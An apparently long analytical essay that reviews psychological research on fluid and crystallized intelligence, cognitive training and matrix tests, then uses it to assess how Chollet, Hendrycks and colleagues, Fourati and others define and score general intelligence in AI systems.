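Knowledge may also help reasoning. A child who knows the word "opposite" has an easier time spotting that one figure is the reverse of another. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, showed that such mutual help, which they call mutualism, could produce the positive manifold without any general ability. They borrowed the mathematics from models of ecosystems, in which species can help one another grow. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, give the equation for the growth of ability i:

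dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability and aᵢ is its growth rate. Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help, which depends on the person's genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when the right-hand side reaches zero, which for any ability above zero means

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

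Each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. Take vocabulary and reasoning, and let each help the other with M = 0.3. Suppose also that the two limits vary equally between people and are completely uncorrelated, so that knowing someone's limit for vocabulary reveals nothing about their limit for reasoning. The abilities themselves will still correlate at

r = (2 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.55

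If memory is added, and it and vocabulary strengthen each other at the same strength but memory has no direct link with reasoning, vocabulary correlates 0.57 with each of the other two abilities, while reasoning and memory correlate only 0.27 with each other. Vocabulary is then the best single indicator of overall performance, because it has mutual effects with more abilities than the others do. Kan and colleagues suppose that society puts people with strong abilities into environments that mainly build valued knowledge. If so, knowledge tests could get their high loadings in much the same way.

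Correlations alone can't settle the matter here, just as they couldn't with Thomson's model. Van der Maas and colleagues show that if every ability helps every other equally, the mutualism model predicts exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Evidence has to come from following people as they develop. Kievit and colleagues, in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017), tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested many of them about a year and a half later. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in matrix reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model described the changes better than models based on g or investment theory. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged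 6 to 8. They also ran simulations to check that such data could have favoured the other models if those had been true.

These studies are the best direct evidence for mutualism, and they count against the idea that influence runs only from reasoning to knowledge. But they are observational. A good school could improve vocabulary and reasoning at slightly different times, which would look like one helping the other. Gignac objected that mutualism should make abilities correlate more strongly as children grow, whereas g is already stable at age three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise is wrong.

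Mutualism can explain the high loadings of knowledge tests, but it doesn't obviously explain why Gf is so close to g. Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, explains this better. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that in this theory, tests draw on general processes more often than on processes specific to one kind of material. These general processes are mostly executive, such as controlling attention. Matrix problems need a lot of this control, and so do many memory and arithmetic tests. Fluid tests therefore overlap with most of the battery, which puts Gf close to g even though no single process is common to all the tests.

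The theory has more trouble with vocabulary, since recalling what a familiar word means takes little executive control. Evidence for the executive processes is also mixed. In *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021) reanalysed data from tasks that required people to suppress responses, switch between tasks and clear items from working memory. Factors that reflected general processing speed were moderately related to what the fluid tests had in common, with slower people doing worse. This link with speed only partly supports a theory that emphasizes control.

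Sarraf and colleagues propose instead that there are two general factors, one associated mainly with Gc and the other mainly with Gf.

### What happens when people have had different chances to learn

The explanations that trace vocabulary back to reasoning all depend on people having had a chance to learn the words. Kvist and Gustafsson tested what happens when some have not, using data from job seekers in Sweden who had taken aptitude tests before vocational training. Of these, 2,358 had gone to school in Sweden, 620 were immigrants from Europe or a few other Western countries, and 591 were immigrants from elsewhere, largely the Middle East and North Africa. The 17 tests included Raven's matrices, number series, and reading and vocabulary in Swedish.

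If Gf drives learning in every field, they reasoned, it should be identical to g among people with similar opportunities. In a mixed population it should not be, because part of the difference in people's knowledge will then reflect where they grew up. The results matched the prediction:

| | Gf loading on g | Gc loading on g |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Schooled in Sweden | 0.98 | 0.80 |
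| European immigrants | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Non-European immigrants | 0.98 | 0.63 |

Within each group, fluid intelligence (Gf) was statistically indistinguishable from general ability (g). The three groups had fairly similar amounts of education, so the main difference was probably where and in what language they were educated.

On average, non-European immigrants scored 3.4 standard deviations below the Swedish-schooled group on crystallized intelligence (Gc) but only 0.4 below on fluid intelligence (Gf). Suppose vocabulary and reasoning correlate 0.7 among people schooled in Sweden (an invented figure), and an employer uses that correlation to estimate applicants' reasoning from a Swedish vocabulary test. The employer would place the average non-European immigrant's reasoning 0.7 × 3.4, or about 2.4, standard deviations below the Swedish-schooled average, instead of the measured 0.4.

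Even tests that look like reasoning tests can have this problem. Kvist and Gustafsson expected one test in the battery, which asked people to follow written instructions, to measure mainly Gf, but across the whole sample it loaded 0.82 on Gc and only 0.17 on Gf. A test of arithmetic word problems measured mostly Gf among people schooled in Sweden, but measured Gf and Gc about equally among non-European immigrants.

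The choice of statistical model can hide all this. Kvist and Gustafsson also fitted a model with a single general factor, and compared it with one that had separate factors for knowledge, visual processing and speed:

| Test | Loading on g, single factor | Loading on g, several factors |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish vocabulary (antonyms) | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Swedish reading | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Number series | 0.51 | 0.80 |
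| Raven's matrices | 0.50 | 0.65 |

In the model with several factors, which fitted far better, the immigrant groups fell further behind on tests with higher loadings on the knowledge factor. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with the tests' loadings on g (0.22 and 0.24). With a single factor, those correlations were 0.84 and 0.86, which would suggest that the groups differed mainly in general ability. The model with several factors favours fluid tests, however, because it has no separate Gf factor and so counts everything they share as g. Kvist and Gustafsson justify that choice by their finding that Gf and g were the same within each group.

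The sample was limited because about 86% of the participants were men, they had applied or agreed to train for particular kinds of work, and nobody took all 17 tests. The claim that Gf has a special place is also open to doubt. Kvist and Gustafsson suggested that Carroll failed to find a perfect relationship between Gf and g in 2003 because his data mixed children with adults, and they proposed repeating the analysis by age. *Does Gf=g?*, a post on a blog about intelligence testing, lists loadings for five age groups. Gf loaded between 0.89 and 0.96 on g, but in four of the five groups another broad ability, usually auditory processing, loaded higher. The evidence that Gf is close to g is therefore stronger than the evidence that no other ability is as close.

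Whether or not Gf is identical to g, a knowledge test indicates general ability only among people who have had similar chances to learn what it covers. When those chances are fairly similar, it can be a very good indicator. Kaufman and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.83 between the general factor in school achievement and the general factor in cognitive tests, in large samples of American children. They still warn against inferring a particular child's ability from low achievement, because the child may have lacked the opportunity to learn. Practice can cause the opposite error, so a score like Ruth's may overstate general ability.

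## Is fluid intelligence the same thing as transfer?

Anyone who wants to use the human theory for machines will be tempted to match crystallized intelligence with breadth and fluid intelligence with transfer. The match is only partial. Fluid and crystallized intelligence differ in how novel a problem is to the person solving it. They do not differ in range, meaning how many kinds of task are involved, and familiar and novel tasks can both be narrow or wide:

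| | Familiar | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Chess openings | A matrix test |
| Wide | A general-knowledge quiz | Several unknown games |

Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, used a quiz with 64 questions from 16 areas of the natural sciences, humanities and social sciences. Questions about chess openings depend just as heavily on memory but cover only a small part of one game. The problems in a matrix test may all be new to the test-taker, but they share a single format. A psychologist could test a wide range of novel tasks by explaining several unfamiliar games to someone and seeing how well that person plays each one.

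The usual definitions contrast novel problems with acquired knowledge and do not mention breadth. Cattell's 1943 definition even tied crystallized ability to a particular field. Someone who knows hundreds of chess openings and little else therefore has crystallized ability but hardly any breadth. This is easy to miss because most knowledge tests cover many subjects. They do so for good reason, since a quiz about chess alone would mainly identify chess players.

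Breadth does not require much stored knowledge either. Karl, who had practised none of the fifty tasks, got as many right as Ruth by working them out, so his breadth came from reasoning. Transfer can also come from knowledge. A Spanish speaker who has never studied Portuguese can follow much of a Portuguese newspaper, mostly thanks to words she already knows. Transfer is a result that fluid intelligence and other abilities can produce.

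There is good evidence that a person's score on a matrix test predicts how well they handle many other novel problems. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) describes a 1983 analysis of tests taken by 241 high school students. The simpler tests clustered by content, verbal with verbal and spatial with spatial. The complex reasoning tests correlated highly with one another whatever their content, and Raven's Progressive Matrices, the best-known matrix test, was at the centre. People who are good at matrices therefore tend to be good at reasoning with words and numbers too. But this is an empirical finding about people, and it doesn't follow from the definition of fluid intelligence. A test-taker could in principle be excellent at matrices and poor at every other kind of novel problem.

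### Does fluid intelligence help people learn new domains?

In many domains, reasoning is not much use at first. A clever new assistant in a wine shop cannot deduce which grape goes into Chablis, so on her first day she will do as badly as any other novice. After six months she may know far more than they do. If fluid intelligence works mainly like this, it has less to do with how well a person first performs in a new domain than with how quickly they learn it. This is roughly the view of learning in general that investment theory proposes.

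Krolo and Bates (2026), in *Bright people know more about wine*, chose wine as a test case because knowing about it brings most people little reward. They gave 525 people a wine test and a brief test of general intelligence. People who scored one standard deviation higher in intelligence scored about 0.31 standard deviations higher in wine knowledge on average. The link remained after controlling for people's jobs, and it was stronger among those with more professional exposure to wine, which fits the idea that people need both ability and opportunity to acquire knowledge.

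But comparing different people at one time cannot show that intelligence led to the knowledge. Growing up in a home where people talk about food, travel and geography might raise both scores. The intelligence test also measured general ability, so the result does not isolate fluid intelligence.

Researchers can get closer to the direction of influence by testing the same people more than once. Scherrer and colleagues tested 341 German students in grades 7 to 9 at the beginning and end of a school year, and registered their analysis in advance. They estimated how much the students' knowledge had changed, apart from measurement error, and checked whether fluid intelligence at the start predicted the change. The relationship was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. Neither enjoyment of thinking (called need for cognition) nor its combination with fluid intelligence significantly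 predicted gains in knowledge.

There was not much change to predict. Knowledge at the start of the year correlated 0.92 with knowledge at the end, after correction for measurement error, which left 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, of the variance in the later scores unexplained. The students also probably differed less in fluid intelligence than teenagers in general do, because they all attended schools in the top track of the German system and nearly half were in classes for the gifted.

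Scherrer and colleagues also reviewed eight earlier longitudinal studies of young people. Fluid intelligence predicted gains in knowledge in most of the studies that tested for this, often over two years or more, though one found the reverse. Kievit and colleagues found that better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Ferrer and McArdle's 2004 study supported the theory for school achievement but not for crystallized ability.

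Most of these results fit a small effect that takes years to show, which would be a poor basis for forecasting how fast a particular person will learn. The longitudinal studies also provide little evidence about new domains, because they mostly measured vocabulary and school knowledge, which the participants had been learning for years. A better test would follow people from their first day of learning a subject that none of them had studied.

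Fluid intelligence did predict one change in the German students. Those who scored higher at the start came to enjoy thinking more during the year (a standardized effect of 0.22), and those who enjoyed thinking more at the start gained more in fluid intelligence (0.38). If these results hold up, fluid intelligence may affect learning partly by changing what people choose to do. But the study was observational, so something the researchers did not measure could explain both links.

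### Does training fluid ability carry over to other tasks?

If fluid intelligence were a general skill at handling novelty, practising it on one demanding task might help people do better on others. In research on training, transfer means specifically that practising one thing improves performance on something else. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, call it near transfer when studying algebra helps with geometry, and far transfer when it helps with Chinese. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice carries over to the extent that two tasks share elements, which would make far transfer rare.

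Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, reported an exception. Their volunteers practised the dual n-back task, which involves following two streams of items at once, such as positions on a screen and spoken letters, and responding whenever an item matches the one n steps earlier in its stream. If n is 2 and the letters are K, T, K, R, the second K is a match. The program adjusted the difficulty to each person's performance. The volunteers trained for about 25 minutes a day on 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. They improved more on matrix tests than people who did not train, and those who trained on more days improved more.

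Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* that this experiment used passive control groups, which did nothing between the two tests. The trained volunteers may simply have tried harder on the second test because they expected to have improved. An active control group, which does some other plausible training, largely removes this problem.

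Hagemann and colleagues describe two later experiments with active control groups. In one, people who trained for 20 days improved on the n-back task by 44% but gained no more on Raven's matrices than people who practised a version that never got harder. In the other, the control group practised searching for objects in pictures. After 20 sessions, the n-back group had not improved significantly more than the others on any ability tested, and its average score had fallen on six of the eight fluid tests.

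A meta-analysis of 87 studies, which Hagemann and colleagues also summarize, shows how quickly the benefit of working-memory training fades as the test becomes less like the training:

| What the test measured | Approximate gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The trained task, or one very similar | 0.8 |
| Other working-memory tasks | 0.3 |
| Non-verbal and verbal ability, reading, arithmetic | below 0.1 |

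Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined results for working-memory training with those for video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise. Far transfer averaged 0.12 standard deviations across all studies, but 0.00 when they counted only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. They found no sign that any kind of training did better than the rest, although the corrected figure for chess rests on only three samples.

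Small samples help explain why some early results looked so good. The median study had about 20 people per group. According to Sala and colleagues, a study that small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations or more. On an IQ scale, that is a gain of at least 12 points from a few weeks of exercises. If the true effect is much smaller, the studies that reach statistical significance will exaggerate it.

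Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, are slightly more hopeful. They distinguished updating training, such as the n-back task, in which people constantly replace what they are holding in mind, from span training, in which people mainly remember a set of items for a short time. Updating training improved performance on tests of things other than working memory by 0.12 standard deviations, or 1.8 points on an IQ scale, while span training improved it by only 0.01. Within working memory, updating training helped with span tasks (0.18), but span training did not reliably help with updating tasks (0.05). If that asymmetry is real, transfer must depend on more than the similarity between two tasks, since that similarity is the same in both directions.

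But neither difference between the two kinds of training quite reached statistical significance. Fu and colleagues also included studies with any sort of control group, and their average of 0.12 is the same as the one that disappeared when Sala and colleagues counted only studies with active controls and corrected for publication bias. The benefit may be small but real, or it may be mostly a placebo effect. In working memory training, people who trained for more than five hours did not gain significantly more than people who trained for less, so these data give little support to the 2008 finding that more training brings more improvement.

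The trials show that a few weeks of practice on a demanding task hardly improves people's reasoning on unrelated ones. Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer does not exist, which goes further than the evidence because the training was short. Participants trained for roughly 10 or 12 hours in the two experiments that failed to repeat the 2008 result. Hagemann and colleagues mention longer and more varied programs, some with promising preliminary results and one that produced no sizable transfer after five weeks.

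A person with high fluid intelligence may do well on many unfamiliar tasks even if learning one of them helps her little with the others. Similarly, Sala and colleagues say that people who excel in several fields do so because they learn each one faster and better than others do, without needing to transfer skills between fields.

### What does a matrix test demand?

Practicing a fluid intelligence test raises scores on it, as Jaeggi and colleagues acknowledged. Taking the test once before may be enough. In a 2017 trial, *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, scores on Raven's matrices and Cattell's Culture Fair test rose over six weeks, but they did not rise significantly more in people who trained their working memory than in people who trained for speed or did not train at all. The most likely reason for the rise is that everyone had taken the tests before.

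Carpenter and colleagues worked out what there is to learn. They studied the advanced version of Raven's matrices, in which each problem comes with eight possible answers. Five types of rule account for nearly all of the problems:

| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Constant in a row | The lines have the same angle all along a row, and a different angle in the next row |
| Progression | One black square, then two, then three |
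| Addition or subtraction | The figures in the first two cells combine to make the third |
| Distribution of three values | Every row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square |
| Distribution of two values | Each figure appears in exactly two of the row's three cells |

The matrix problem whose answer is the star and circle is of the last type. Many problems combine several rules. In one easy example, each row has a diamond, a triangle and a square, with one set each of dark, striped and clear lines. The lines are vertical in the first row, horizontal in the second and oblique in the third. The third row already contains a triangle and a diamond, with striped and clear lines, so the answer is a square with dark oblique lines.

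Twelve students solved 34 of the problems while they thought aloud and a device tracked their eyes. They all worked in small steps, comparing pairs of cells and finding one rule before going on to the next. The number of rules in a problem, not counting constant rules, accounted for 57% of the variance in error rates across problems.

A test-taker also has to see which parts of the picture follow the same rule. In one hard problem, each cell contains a mixture of rectangles, curves and straight lines. The test-taker can find the rules only by grouping the shapes by whether they are horizontal or vertical. The natural guess is that each kind of shape has its own rule, but grouping them that way doesn't reveal the rules.

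Carpenter and colleagues suspected that several rules are hard to handle because people must keep track of what they have found and what they still have to find. They tested this on 45 students with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They taught everyone a strategy that always works and had them practise it. With this strategy, a puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks take 127, and the player has to remember a chain of unfinished goals along the way. Errors on these puzzles correlated 0.77 with errors on Raven's matrices. Without the nine lowest scorers, the correlation was 0.57.

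This is a problem for the view that fluid intelligence is the ability to cope with novelty. The students already knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, yet ranking them by their errors gave much the same order as the matrix test. Much of the difference in people's matrix test scores may therefore come from their ability to keep several things in mind, which matters in long familiar tasks as well as in new ones.

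Working memory only partly explains how well people solve matrices. Hagemann and colleagues had 60 people solve matrices while doing a second task. People did worse when the second task occupied the part of working memory that controls attention, but differences between the second tasks explained only 15% of the variance in matrix scores. Carpenter and colleagues wrote two computer programs, one that performed like the median student and one like the best. The better program could keep track of more goals, but it could also find more abstract rules.

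Practice probably affects the finding of rules most. Someone who has never seen a matrix problem has to come up with the idea that a figure might appear in exactly two cells out of three. If Ruth has studied the five types, she only has to check which of them fits. A problem with three features then takes her at most fifteen checks, once she has seen which parts belong together. Every picture may still be new to her, but the kind of problem is not. (The Flynn effect may partly reflect the same kind of learning.)

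Ruth still has to separate the features and remember how far she has got, so her score will still reflect some of what psychologists mean by fluid intelligence. It will be a much weaker measure of whether she could have found the rules by herself, which is the part of the test closest to transfer.

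## How has the distinction entered definitions of machine generality?

Ruth can get better at matrix problems by studying the five types of rule, without getting any better at finding rules. A developer can do the same for a machine on a far larger scale. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, built a definition of intelligence around this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In 2025 a group of 33 researchers instead used the whole CHC hierarchy as a checklist of what a generally intelligent machine should be able to do.

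### Skill and what it costs to acquire

Chollet objected that AI researchers mostly compared machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games and video games. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs contests based on his work, says developers can give a system skill at a particular task through unlimited training data or unlimited priors, meaning whatever the system contains before it starts learning the task. A chess program's developers, for example, can build in thousands of opening moves or let the program play millions of games. The program does become skilled at chess, but that skill is weak evidence of how it would cope with a game nobody had prepared it for.

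He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill. He linked this to Cattell's theory of fluid and crystallized intelligence, noting that AI researchers had long worked with two ideas of intelligence, a collection of skills (roughly crystallized intelligence) and a general ability to learn (roughly fluid intelligence).

In words, a task adds to a system's intelligence in proportion to

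skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over all the tasks in some chosen scope:

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p × G / (P + E)]

Here θ is the skill level the system has to reach, and ω is how much the evaluator values the task. The sum runs over the courses of training that would bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p.

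The other three quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task at level θ. H(S) is its length in bits, and H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S with the help of x. Then

P = [H(S) − H(S | system at the start)] / H(S)

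E = Σ [H(S | system now) − H(S | system now, new data)] / H(S)

G = H(S | best training solution, system at the start) / H(S)

P is the share of the solution that the system had before training. E is the sum of the new information that the system could get from the data at each step. G, the generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing when one combines the system's priors with the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples.

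Suppose Mei and Oskar learn the same unfamiliar card game, whose solution takes 1,000 bits. Both know other card games, which gives them 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. A set of practice games contains another 400. The last 400 concern situations that come up only in real play, so G is 0.4. Mei learns everything the practice games have to teach in one pass, and her E is 0.4. Oskar plays the same games four times before any of it sinks in. The information is still new to him each time, so it counts each time, and his E is 1.6. Both end up playing at a level of 0.9. With a single course of training and a task value of 1, their results are

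Mei: 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.6

Oskar: 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.2 + 1.6) = 0.2

They play equally well, but the formula makes Mei's result three times as high. If the practice games had covered every situation in real play, G and both results would have been 0. Ruth's fifty practised tasks would likewise add nothing to her intelligence on this definition, however many she got right.

The formula counts only relevant information against a system, so a trillion words of training text that have no bearing on the card game would not lower a language model's score. Chollet mentions that one could also measure efficiency in computation, time and energy, but he leaves these out of the formula. A system that tried a billion candidate rules to learn from three examples would therefore count as very efficient.

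Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces something. Chollet published the ARC puzzles alongside it as a practical substitute. In each puzzle, the solver works out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100% on the third version in November 2026. Such a score doesn't measure how much relevant material the model's training contained, so it isn't enough to calculate the model's result under the formula.

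*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives the main criticism of relying on such puzzles, that they may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a machine that fails them must lack something important. I think that answer is reasonable for failures, but it does not address whether a machine that succeeds has more than an aptitude for these puzzles.

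*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, raises a broader doubt. One speaker accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. People's fluid intelligence is only weakly linked to their later gains in knowledge. This gives the doubt some support, because it suggests that a person can be good at solving novel problems without learning quickly.

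Chollet's measure also differs from transfer. A system that performs very well in an unfamiliar domain because its training gave it many relevant ideas has excellent transfer, but those ideas lower its score under Chollet's formula.

### The CHC hierarchy as a checklist

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Kevin McGrew, who combined Cattell and Horn's model with Carroll's, is one of the authors. They adapted the broad abilities of CHC theory into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and described tasks for testing each one:

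| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a fact in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list after adding to it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
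| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models, so the 57% figure applies to an older generation of systems, not the best current ones.

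AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* attributes most of the 30-point gain to image support, audio support, better mathematics and a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). In the table, though, the largest single gain is in on-the-spot reasoning, from 0 to 7. Visual and auditory processing together account for 10 of the 30 points. This is a real gain in breadth but less obviously one in intelligence, since a deaf mathematician would lose most of the auditory points without being considered worse at reasoning.

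The total resembles an IQ score but depends more on how the abilities are weighted. People's abilities correlate positively, so reweighting a human test battery usually changes their ranking only a little. GPT-5, however, scores 97% if only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count, and 30% if only working memory, the two kinds of long-term memory, and vision count. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights, which they chose to prioritize breadth, are one option among many.

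Sorting the ten domains back into Cattell's two abilities raises the same difficulty. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) needed a fluid and a crystallized score for a mathematical model of how AI might affect human thinking. They counted reasoning, working memory and speed as fluid, which gave GPT-5 a fluid score of 46.7%. They counted knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and both kinds of long-term memory as crystallized, which gave it a crystallized score of 66.0%. They left out vision and hearing.

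The gap between those scores depends heavily on which group includes the zero score for memory storage. Moving storage to the fluid group changes the scores to 35% and 82.5%. Jolakoski and colleagues call their figures a calibration of the model, not a validated comparison with people, which is about as much as the figures can support.

### Can strength in one domain make up for weakness in another?

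An arithmetic mean can be high even when one of the ten scores is 0. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is 0 if any score is 0. GPT-5 scored 0 for long-term memory storage, so its geometric mean is 0.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential domain. He uses a family of averages that includes both of these means:

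M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

The ten scores are s₁ to s₁₀, and p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still, and for very large negative p it approaches the lowest of the ten scores. A machine with 57% in every domain would get 57% at every value of p. Fourati plots M(p) from −1 to 1 and takes its average height as the coherence score. His results use an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5:

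| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

The 16% is an artefact of how Fourati handled zeros, replacing them with a tiny number so that the formula would work for negative p. The tenth root of a product containing a tiny number need not be tiny. The choice of that number also affects the coherence score. GPT-5's coherence score would be about 22% with an exact zero for memory storage and about 36% with a storage score of 1%, even though no user would notice the difference in storage.

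Fourati points out that GPT-5 solved 10% to 18% of a hard set of ARC puzzles, depending on the version of the model, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a share of puzzles solved and an average over ten domains are measured on different scales, so the percentages could be close by coincidence.

The better argument for his approach is that one missing ability can limit the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They say a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. They also describe how developers work around weak memory storage by giving a model long documents to reread each time. They regard this as expensive and inadequate for work that lasts weeks, but it shows that one ability can partly substitute for another. An average that falls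 to zero whenever one score is zero doesn't allow for that.

Whether an average is suitable depends on its purpose, as the case of Henry Molaison shows. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. He kept an above-average IQ, yet he could not live independently. A geometric mean that included memory storage would put him near zero. That score would be too low as a measure of his intelligence, but it has some merit as a warning to a potential employer.

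### Is covering ten domains still breadth?

Changing how the ten scores are averaged does not change what they measure. A machine could get a perfectly even profile by being trained equally on every domain. Aguilera Briones says that breadth in the CHC-based definition means coverage across domains, not generalization beyond the data a system was trained on.

He rates definitions of AGI on five criteria, including generality. A definition can rate highly on generality either by fixing a broad set of domains in advance or by requiring transfer to conditions the system was not prepared for. The CHC-based definition does the first and Chollet's does the second, yet he gives both the same ratings on all five criteria. He assigned all the ratings himself, so they are weak as measurements, but they illustrate how easily the word "generality" covers both breadth and transfer.

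The obvious reply is that on-the-spot reasoning is one of the ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as solving novel problems that a system cannot solve by relying exclusively on learned habits and schemas, which is close to the definition of fluid intelligence. They divide its ten points as follows:

| Part of on-the-spot reasoning | Points available | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 2 |
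| Induction | 4 | 2 |
| Understanding what others believe | 2 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | 0 |

The reply is correct but incomplete, because a system could score 90% without solving a single novel problem. Under a geometric mean, a zero for reasoning would make the total zero, so Fourati's argument about averages is also relevant here.

The part closest to Chollet's idea is adaptation, which is worth one point in a hundred. Its example is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker is told only whether each choice was right and must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. The rule changes without warning. Even this tests transfer only if the system has not trained on the same kind of exercise. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use similar new ones, in case a developer has trained a model on the test. That would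 catch a model that had memorized answers, but probably not one that had learned the types of problem, as Ruth could with matrices.

A more basic difficulty with giving transfer its own row is that transfer can occur in any of the ten domains. One could test a model's reading in a language its training did not include, or its auditory processing on an unfamiliar musical scale. A test of transfer would therefore need a second column beside the existing scores, showing how well the system does in parts of each domain that its training left out. A high score for on-the-spot reasoning cannot replace these scores, because Carpenter and colleagues' finding that reasoning tests correlate regardless of content is about people, not machines.

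Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop intelligence as a target altogether. They argue that the concept has no stable definition, and they show that models' scores on ARC do not closely track the preferences of human users. They propose measuring generality as the performance one should expect on a task drawn at random from the environment that matters:

generality of model M = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

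f(t) is the model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the probability distribution over tasks. The evaluator can draw new tasks from Q, which a fixed benchmark doesn't allow. But if the model's developers know Q and train for it, the result still reflects breadth rather than transfer.

Dhar and colleagues describe an engineer who builds a robot for handball and badminton, which then fails at polo. Another engineer optimizes a robot for all three sports, and it succeeds at all of them. They credit the second robot with learning something that transfers, but its engineer had prepared it for polo, so a test of transfer would need a fourth sport. They also offer a mathematical result that training on many tasks gives stronger guarantees about unseen ones, but it assumes that the unseen tasks come from the same Q.

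Dhar and colleagues note that an average can hide important differences, since one model may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore add a second measure, which looks at how widely a model's successes spread across levels of difficulty and counts a narrower spread as more general. By this measure, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores about 32 times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 10. The measure gives some information about consistency, but it is not enough on its own to measure how general a useful system is.

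### Achievement and intelligence

In *Defining intelligence* (2024), the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai proposed a distinction between intelligence and achievement that is closer to the one between breadth and transfer. They define both human and artificial intelligence by the maximal capacity to achieve novel goals. A high score on the kinds of task a system was trained on shows what they call artificial achievement, or expertise. They concluded that the evidence available in 2024 pointed more to achievement than to intelligence.

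Schools similarly distinguish achievement tests, which measure how much pupils have learned of what they were taught, from intelligence tests, which are meant to measure what pupils can do with material they were not taught. Children's results on the two largely agree when they have had similar opportunities to learn. Two AI models may have trained on completely different material, so similar achievement is much weaker evidence that they are similarly intelligent.

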